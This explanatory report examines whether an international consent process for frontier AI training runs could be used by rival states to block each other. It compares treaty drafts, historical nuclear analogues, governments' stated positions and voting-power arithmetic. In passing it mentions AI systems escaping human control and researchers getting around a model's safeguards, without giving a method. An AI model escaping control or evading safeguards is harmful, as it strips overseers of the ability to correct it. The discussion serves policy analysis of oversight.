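# The fear that rivals would use an international AI approval process as a weapon

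## What an international approval process for AI training would involve

An international approval process for AI training would require an international body's consent before a training run could start or continue. Researchers have proposed such agreements because they worry that a developer will build an AI system that escapes human control, or one that criminals and hostile states can use as a weapon. The body could refuse dangerous projects, but governments fear that other members would also use it to block rivals' projects and give safety as the reason.

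As of December 2026, no international body exists to approve AI training. All evidence about how members of one would behave comes from analogy with organizations that inspect nuclear plants, settle trade disputes or approve sensitive exports.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. Such runs are rare and expensive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimated that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each making a frontier run once or twice a year. That would be five to twenty runs a year, few enough for an approval body to review individually.

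Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which runs need consent. The threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A run's total is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Training GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have taken the same chips forty years.

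*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP, as the point where a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous training runs, but it also produces many more applications, which gives a hostile member more chances to obstruct one.

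Few people defend FLOP as a good measure of risk. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas operations can be counted. A FLOP threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years. Somebody would have to keep lowering the threshold, and members could fight over each revision.

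### Consent, notice and inspection

Prior approval is stricter than other ways governments can oversee AI training. Under a notification rule, the developer announces a training run and then proceeds; officials can object but cannot delay it. With inspection afterwards, officials examine records, chips or the finished model and punish any violations. Under prior approval, the developer must wait for permission before starting the run. Belfield treats notification and approval as stages in the development of national regulation. Companies would first give notice of a planned run, later submit a structured risk assessment, and may eventually need advance permission, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do.

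Scher and colleagues want approval to be required before a model is trained, because once it exists, thieves can copy it and its owner can publish it. They argue that if a model is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its everyday use as well as its training, which would take far more invasive measures.

Regulators who must approve training before it starts have the least evidence to go on, because there is no model to test yet. Even testing a finished model gives less certainty than an outsider might expect. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording prompts can significantly change a model's test scores, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about who should have to prove what. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, though they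 concede that nobody can yet explain how a system reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a system is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them and the public to act.

Who bears the burden of proof affects how easily a rival could block training. If the applicant must prove that training is safe and science cannot prove it, a hostile reviewer will always have a respectable reason to refuse. If the reviewer must prove danger, obstruction is harder, but a reviewer with honest concerns will also find it harder to refuse.

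Politicization means deciding a case by the applicant's alliances or rivalries instead of the agreed criteria. Suppose two laboratories file the same safety evidence, and a member state approves its ally's training run but refuses its rival's. Anyone who saw only the refusal could easily mistake it for caution. Comparing the two decisions exposes the motive, but there are so few frontier runs each year that a refused run may have no similar case to compare it with.

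The default outcome is what happens to an application if the body reaches no decision. For example, if the members cannot agree on a training run within sixty days, a treaty could either let the developer begin or require it to keep waiting. If the default is to wait, a member that wants to stop a run never has to argue against it.

### One application under the MIRI draft

The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They offer it as an example, describe its numbers as guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

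The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a little less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. The ban starts at 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Anyone may carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, so only runs between that level and the ban need it.

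Under the draft treaty, a rival's inspector could delay medium-sized training and any larger project seeking an exemption, which the draft allows for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. The inspector could not delay a new frontier run, because the treaty would already have forbidden it, so the draft is an imperfect guide to the fear. Still, nobody has published a fuller set of rules for consent, and a later treaty could apply the same rules to bigger runs.

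Imagine that France has joined the agreement and that a French company plans a run of 10²³ FLOP.

The French government reports the company's training run to the Coalition Technical Body and submits all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. The Body is the organization's own staff, who inspect, evaluate and report to the member states. They may ask for any further documents, and may deny the run solely because they didn't get enough access to the data. They pass information about declared runs to the United States and China, so both governments learn the company's plans whether or not it gets permission.

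**Technical review.** American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which the technical staff maintain. An application fails if the code uses any unlisted method, even a harmless one. The staff also decide in advance which small changes the company may make during training.

Both sets of inspectors must be present at the data center and approve in writing before training begins. Either set may refuse or demand modifications. The draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for an answer, so either set can also block training by not answering. France has no say at this point, although the training would take place on its soil.

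**Monitoring.** Once training starts, the technical staff may watch it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building.

If the monitoring finds worrying abilities or behavior, the technical staff can order the company to pause training until they consider it safe to continue. The order can cover a whole class of training runs, and the draft doesn't limit how long the pause can last.

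The draft's governing board is the Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the technical staff and makes the organization's binding decisions. Its only members at first are the United States and China. They appoint the head of the technical staff for a four-year term and can recall that person. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical staff.

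Together, these rules let either power stop a run but not push one through alone. On a plain reading, a Chinese veto could not make up for a missing American approval, since the inspectors represent their governments and not the technical staff. But either country could use its veto to cancel an order to pause its own run. The arrangement is therefore strict before training but weak during it, when the evidence of danger is likely to be better. People whose main concern is safety may find that weakness more troubling than a rival's ability to obstruct runs.

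Changes to the thresholds have a different default. The head of the technical staff can lower a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the earlier, looser threshold returns after thirty days unless the Council approves the change.

A government that thinks a refusal was political has little recourse. It can raise a concern with the government that refused, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. After that the matter goes to the Executive Council, where the refusing government has a seat and a veto. Leaving the treaty takes twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It could still face sabotage or military strikes if others find credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

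Scher and colleagues accept so much power to block because they think that neither Washington nor Beijing would join an agreement it could not verify for itself, and that a small council can act faster than a large one. They also consider it a strength that one member can prevent the others from loosening the rules. They think the danger of extinction is so high that wrongly refusing a training run is a small loss by comparison. A government that expects great benefits from the run, or suspects its rival of training in secret, will weigh that loss against the danger differently.

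### Two proposals that place the decision elsewhere

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development above a threshold may continue only while the risk stays acceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries, would set the threshold and judge the risk. They would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure that development paused.

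These institutes are government bodies, though moving the decision from diplomats to testers might make it somewhat less political. The proposal has no voting rule for institutes that disagree. It also does not make clear what happens when they are unsure about a model. It says they "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but requires a pause only if they determine that it is not. An institute may be able to get deep access only to models from its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. This would protect a developer from a rival's testers but give the rival little reason to believe the verdict. China's place is also uncertain because, at the time of the proposal, it had no official national institute, only five organizations that together did similar work.

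Belfield's International AI Agency takes its model from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for civil nuclear facilities and inspects them. The new agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and help to spread the benefits of AI. It would not approve individual runs. If advance permission ever came, it would come from each country's own regulator. (A related scheme, from Robert Trager and others, would certify whole countries instead of single runs.)

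This moves the power to block more than it removes it. Belfield pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would withhold the most advanced AI chips from any state that failed to meet the agency's standards. An unfair verdict would then hurt a country's whole AI industry rather than one company's project, and the harm would come soon because such chips become outdated within years or even months. Belfield expects US allies to found the agency without China, given the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Chinese officials outside the agency could hardly obstruct an American training run, but the agency could influence Chinese training only through the denial of chips.

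| Stage | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Home government reports to the technical staff | Cloud companies report customers' computing use; institutes may ask developers for a safety case | Developer notifies its own government |
| Technical review | Technical staff, with US and Chinese inspectors | Safety institutes and accredited auditors | National regulator or outside assessors |
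| Decision | US and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | Safety institutes, through tests during development | National regulator, if permission becomes a requirement |
| Monitoring | Technical staff | Safety institutes | National regulator; the agency checks compliance |
| Pause | Technical staff, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Institutes judge; governments enforce | National authorities |

### Where things stand in December 2026

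Governments have agreed to far less than this. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But in the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". Neither passage mentions advance notice of training runs or consent to them.

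The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

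Scher and colleagues sketch a route to their treaty in stages. Leaders first issue joint declarations. Their officials then open secure channels and give each other advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits come next, and the full agreement, with its inspectors and vetoes, comes later still. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the advance notice of training runs that should go with it is missing.

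Two proposals followed on November 30. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). This resembles prior approval, except that the laboratories would make the agreement among themselves. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could one day grow into an approval process, but Burnham has not proposed a body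 that could refuse a training run.

The most recent debate is about how to measure progress. OpenAI's leaders want to use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An approval body would face the same disagreement, since a member that disputes the measure can dispute every decision based on it.

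## Which governments voice the fear, and in what terms

The earliest clear case dates from 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority that would own or license nuclear activity. The Soviet Union objected that a hostile majority would control the authority. It also objected to so much foreign interference in its affairs, whoever was in charge.

Both objections have returned in the debate about AI. One is that rivals would misuse the body, and the other is that no outside body should decide, however fairly it behaves. Officials often raise them together, but procedural safeguards can answer only the first. A veto, a deadline or a right of appeal may reassure a government that expects to lose votes, but would do little to reassure one that rejects outside authority on principle.

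### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens would need a licence from it for less dangerous work, such as running research reactors and producing some power, much as an AI developer would need approval before a training run. Running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime.

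Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto on punishments for atomic violations. Under the UN Charter, the Council could penalize a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty against itself. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for long debate. But he gave no rule for how the Authority itself would vote on licences or on where to put its plants.

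Mexico tried to fill part of this gap with an amendment, recorded in a committee text from the United Nations (1946). It provided that the great powers' veto "shall have no relation to the work of the authority" and that no government could veto the Authority's performance of its duties under the treaty. The Commission's first report recommended nearly the same wording, which removed the veto but did not specify what majority decisions would require instead.

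Soviet diplomats could guess how votes in the Authority would go. The Commission had twelve members, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December 1946 ten of them voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes the session). If the Authority's members had split the same way, the Soviet Union would have lost even under a three-quarters rule. The vote is only a rough guide, because a country could support the plan without siding with Washington on every licence.

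Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch within five days. He proposed a treaty to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks, as quoted in a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty on control.

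Gromyko attacked the plan again in the Security Council on March 5, 1947. According to a newspaper report of the speech, Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he accused the United States of trying to monopolize atomic energy. He said unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited "interference with a nation's internal affairs". He also said the majority on the control body could make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill.

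Only the complaint about the majority expresses a fear of rivals, since the complaint about interference would apply to any outside body. There is some evidence that Soviet leaders meant it. In a November 1946 cable, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed to Stalin that their disarmament plan include an institute for international control, created through the Security Council. The cable is in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Soviet leaders were apparently willing to consider an outside body if it was set up through a council where they held a veto.

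Baruch refused to allow that veto because it would also have shielded a country that broke the rules. A treaty on AI training would face the same dilemma, because a veto that protects an honest applicant from a hostile majority would also protect a violator from punishment.

It is hard to know how much either objection mattered to Stalin. The University of Maryland Digital Archive describes him and Molotov as following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the official Soviet reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union was also rushing to build its own bomb, which gave it reason to oppose even a perfectly fair authority. The plan had failed by early 1947, so nobody saw how the majority would have treated a Soviet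 application.

### What American officials have said

In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it offered to place the technology under an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. It could expect most of the votes to go its way. The United States leads in AI today, but its officials reject international control of AI outright.

"We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Security Council debate in September 2025, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, he argued that too much regulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes AI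 more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said impede progress. He said the path to a better world lay in the independence and sovereignty of nations.

Kratsios objected to any outside body. He did not say that China, or anyone else, would use one to hold back American companies.

Kratsios (2026) repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments that international efforts were either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He accused bureaucrats who wanted more control of using safety as a pretext. That accusation is part of the fear of rivals, but he did not mention a competitor seeking time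 to catch up. As a historical warning, he cited nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades.

In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. American diplomats prepared the statement for the UN First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on October 27, 2025. They also complained that certain states persistently break arms control agreements and that foreign governments support criminals who attack American infrastructure. They did not connect either complaint to AI governance, though a reader could infer that they would not trust those states with a vote on American training runs.

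The official text that comes closest to voicing the fear of rivals is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among the plan's actions. In the plan, the administration complains that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and are increasingly open to influence from the Chinese Communist Party. The administration therefore believes that a rival is gaining power over such bodies, but it is referring to influence over rules and standards. Readers would have to infer for themselves that a Chinese official could block an American training run.

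American officials have also rejected compulsory permission at home. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order sets up voluntary access, in which developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. This suggests that the administration dislikes prior approval itself, even when no other country has a vote, and better voting rules would not persuade officials who hold that view.

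Washington has since opened talks with Beijing on AI risks, so its hostility to international bodies does not extend to all cooperation. Either government can refuse a two-party agreement, whereas a vote in a larger body may bind a government that opposed it.

### American analysts on what rivals would do

Some analysts outside government openly state the fear that officials only imply. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that China and other countries are working to "hobble the technological superiority of the United States". They warn that if Washington accepts new limits on its AI industry, others will take advantage of them to catch up or pull ahead. Keegan McBride was then at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation.

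Their evidence is of mixed value. They point to the European Union's digital laws, which have spread beyond Europe and led some companies to withhold AI models from European customers. These laws burden American firms, but that doesn't show they were meant to slow a rival. European officials could have passed them to protect privacy or competition. Chinese spending on networks and data centers abroad is also a poor example, because it is ordinary competition for markets and influence. Cooperation between Russia and China on more authoritarian norms for the internet is a better example, because rival governments worked together to shape international rules, although they were not deciding another country's applications.

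McBride and Thierer also argue that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, which will break their commitments when their security is at stake. Such cheating is a different danger from obstruction, but a country could do both by voting against its rival's training runs on the governing board while carrying out its own in secret. A deadline or an appeal would help the rival get a decision, but detecting the secret runs would take inspection and other means of verification.

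They also object to outside authority, arguing that an agreement limiting what AI systems may say could conflict with the American constitution's protection of speech, and asking who would decide what "safe" means. Two years earlier, Thierer (2023) had gone further in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calling control by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He also objects to a general requirement that developers prove their technology harmless before using it, because society would lose useful products and the chance to learn by trial and error. Like the executive order, this is an argument against prior approval by anyone.

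Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, have a similar fear of China but draw the opposite conclusion, that Washington should join international forums because staying away gives Beijing influence. They argue that if Chinese rules for AI spread, Chinese companies will export their models more easily, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They add that China's diplomacy earns goodwill in developing countries even if it is mostly for show.

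Chinese ideas of AI safety can be political. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published a safety benchmark that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. An international body might never adopt such a test, but if it left "safety" undefined, a Chinese reviewer could apply a standard already used in China and reject an American model for its answers about Taiwan. American officials would see the rejection as political, though Chinese officials might consider it proper.

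The disagreement between the two pairs of analysts depends partly on what kind of body they are talking about. An American company that sells abroad must follow foreign standards whether or not its government helped to write them, so Wong and Fedasiuk have a strong case for taking part in standards bodies. A country outside an approval treaty would not need the body's consent, unless members could punish it by some other means, such as withholding chips. Staying out therefore offers more protection from an approval process than from standards, which gives McBride and Thierer's argument more force there. But if America stayed out, nobody would be checking rival training runs on its behalf.

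### China's fear of exclusive clubs

Chinese officials have objected more openly than American ones to rivals who restrict AI for their own advantage. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. China followed it with several other proposals, including a 2024 plan to help other countries build up their AI and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, according to Wong and Fedasiuk. The 2025 plan treats the UN as the main place to govern AI, according to CSIS, and aims to reduce the gap between rich and poor countries.

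Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, made the complaint in more detail at the same Security Council debate as Kratsios. He opposed cutting supply chains, drawing ideological lines and "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the UN transcript. The last of these is much the same behavior that people fear from an approval body. Ma did not name the United States, but CSIS reads his remarks as clearly referring to US export controls. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day, China also warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

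China has direct experience of a rival's licensing power. Its developers depend heavily on American chips, and the US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips they may buy. A Chinese company planning a large training run may therefore already need American permission to buy the hardware. The department has no duty to treat Chinese and American applicants alike, because the controls exist partly to preserve an American lead.

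Chris McGuire worked on AI policy toward China in President Joe Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he said that Chinese companies and leaders had repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. He estimated that China would make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He put China eight months behind the United States and thought tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months.

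McGuire calls this the best way to achieve long-term safety, arguing that Beijing will bargain seriously about AI risks only if it is far behind and afraid of American capabilities. He may be right about bargaining, but his proposal also gives Chinese officials a good reason to be suspicious, because an experienced American policymaker is recommending that his country use its licensing power to slow a rival's AI and justifying this as safety policy.

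Before 2026, the United States and China held only one official dialogue on AI, in 2024. McGuire, who was a participant in the wider dispute, reports that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He takes this as evidence that Beijing wanted technology more than safety, but it is also what one would expect from a government that thinks its rival is using security as an excuse.

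He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe that concessions to Washington in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. This is an American's summary of Chinese writing and does not settle what China's leaders think. Still, anyone who holds such views would expect an AI approval process to favor whoever was ahead when it began.

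China's stated answer is a wider membership. Ma wanted the UN to have the central role and the rules to rest on broad consensus. A large membership would make it harder for Western governments to dominate the body, and if consensus required every member to agree, China could block any decision it disliked. CSIS thinks the Communist Party also wants to blunt American leadership and gain influence among developing countries. A government can both fear its rivals and want an advantage over them, and both motives would lead it to choose the same forum.

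China is building an organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a place to cooperate on innovation and have not proposed that it approve training runs. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which works to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had twenty-four signatories by the summer of 2026.

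The Chinese position on outside authority is less clear. Ma called for AI to stay under human control and supported common norms and standards, but he did not offer to let a UN body approve or refuse training in China. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, China's AI safety framework of September 2025 stresses protecting national sovereignty. Chinese texts are therefore evidence of a fear of rivals, at least where small groups and national export controls are concerned. It is a guess that Beijing would accept a requirement for outside approval if the procedure were fair.

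### Russia and countries with little computing power

The Russian representative at the 2025 debate came closest to Gromyko's old complaint. According to the United Nations transcript, the representative said that Western states hold an unnatural share of the Security Council's fifteen seats, and that countries wanting to keep their technological lead might use this to impose a "narrow self-serving approach" on everyone else. The representative also criticized the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as closed or unrepresentative, and asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible. In Russia's view, the same small group of countries would decide.

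This explicitly states the fear of rivals, although it concerned military AI and general rules rather than consent to training. McBride and Thierer had asked almost the same question about who defines "safe", from the other side of the rivalry. Russia's choice of target is odd because it can veto Security Council decisions. It may have worried less about losing a binding vote there than about Western states using the Council to give their own rules more authority. Russia said it supported UN bodies in which all countries take part equally, provided they respect state sovereignty.

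Countries with smaller AI industries mostly spoke about access. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that AI "must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly" and wanted the UN to anchor its governance. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, objected that a few countries and companies control both how AI is developed and how its rules are written. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, put sovereignty first among his concerns but also asked for equal access to the technology. He said Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but about 1 percent of the world's capacity to store and process data.

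These governments would rarely apply for approval of a frontier training run. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. A low compute threshold could still subject their projects to approval, and an approval body run by the leading powers might preserve the present ranking. The MIRI draft treaty would give them reason to worry, because under it France would have no say in approving a French run.

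Some smaller countries support international control of AI. Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, told the Council that the world urgently needs a regulatory framework for AI, and called for independent audits. But many governments care more about getting the technology than about restraining it. Before the UN's first full session on AI governance in July 2026, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An approval body that gave these governments only the power to refuse would not meet that priority.

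### The American shutdown of June 2026

In New Delhi, Kratsios promised other countries AI they could own and control. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the data centers and other infrastructure American companies could supply. He also criticized a Biden administration export rule for putting partners such as India in a second tier. Four months later, a US government order cut off users around the world from two American models.

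Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, including Americans. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

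The order came ten days after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI, had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but does not claim to know. The technical concern may have been sound, but too little evidence had been published for outsiders to tell whether the order was a precaution or retaliation.

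The shutdown is an imperfect comparison for an approval process because it affected existing models and one national government ordered it under export law. But it shows how a licensing power can affect people who have no part in the decision. A foreign hospital or ministry that used the models could not vote on the order, and its own government could not overrule it. Kratsios's offer of locally owned data centers would not have helped customers who reached the models through Anthropic's servers.

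Some foreign governments might conclude from this that they should never depend on another country's permission. Others might prefer an international body, where they would at least have a say, to decisions that Washington makes alone. Both reactions are inferences, since Rasser writes about American policy and does not report what other governments said.

Rasser proposes a permanent American agency to review the security risks of advanced models, with emergency powers and a path for allies to recognize each other's findings. He expects critics to say that whoever holds power would politicize it. He answers that the June order was already open to politics because officials had no established way to test the evidence or choose a milder remedy. This is a serious reply to the fear that procedures invite abuse, but it carries less weight for an international body, which, unlike an American agency,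 might have many foreign rivals on its governing board.

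## How voting rules decide who can stop a training run

Rivals on a governing board pose less of a threat if they cannot block an application without help from other members. How much help they need depends on the voting rule, above all on whether members vote to approve a run or to reject it.

### Counting a blocking minority

A blocking minority is the smallest number of members whose refusal to support a decision stops it. If a board has n members and a decision needs q votes, the decision can still pass when n − q members refuse to support it. One more refusal stops it, so the blocking minority is n − q + 1.

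*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members. Suppose an AI board of the same size needed two-thirds of its members, or 24, to approve a run. It would take twelve members to block one, and they could do so without voting no or giving a reason, because abstaining or staying away also withholds a vote. A treaty could instead count only yes and no votes. If ten members abstained under that rule, approval would take 17 of the remaining 25 votes, and nine opponents could block it.

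Now suppose the members use a reversed vote, in which a proposal passes unless enough of them vote to stop it. If stopping the run takes 24 votes, twelve supporters can save it, and its opponents need twice as many votes as before.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses both kinds of rule. According to Wasil and colleagues, its 41-member council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, for most decisions, so 14 members can block one. But when one country demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. Eleven members can therefore ensure that it goes ahead. This reversed vote protects the inspectors, but in an AI treaty it would protect the developer, because training would begin unless enough members voted to stop it.

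Some schemes would give large states more votes than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this for AI chips with a built-in security processor, which could enforce internationally agreed rules on how owners use them. They warn that if a major state cannot block new rules alone, others could collude against it. A hostile majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, perhaps to make a leading developer share its technology. They write that blocking a rule takes n − k votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass, but the correct figure is n − k + 1. If a rule needs 70 votes out of 100, it still passes with 30 against, so blocking it takes 31.

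### Coleman's measures of voting power

The number of votes needed to block a decision is the same whether a board approves nearly everything or almost nothing. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, by the sociologist James Coleman (1968), proposed a way to measure how easily a group can reach a decision and how far each member can prevent one. Scholars usually cite the 1971 version.

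*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) describes a method that treats all 2ⁿ possible combinations of yes and no votes among n members as equally likely. The group's power to act is the share of combinations in which the proposal passes. A member's power to prevent action is the share of those passing combinations that would fail if that member switched from yes to no.

Take three members, A, B and C, who decide by majority. They can vote in eight ways, and the proposal passes in four of them, one where all three vote yes and three where exactly two do. The power to act is therefore 4/8, or 1/2. If A switches from yes to no, the proposal fails in two of the four passing cases, those where only one other member votes yes. A's power to prevent action is therefore 2/4, or 1/2, and the same goes for B and C.

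When two members must both say yes for a proposal to pass, only one of the four possible combinations of votes passes it, so their power to act is 1/4. Either member can defeat that combination by voting no, so each member's power to prevent action is 1, the highest possible.

Coleman also measured the power to initiate action, which is the share of failing vote combinations that a member could make pass by switching to yes. It is 1/2 for each of the three members under majority rule and 1/3 for each of the two who must agree. A government that insists on a veto therefore loses some of its power to initiate action.

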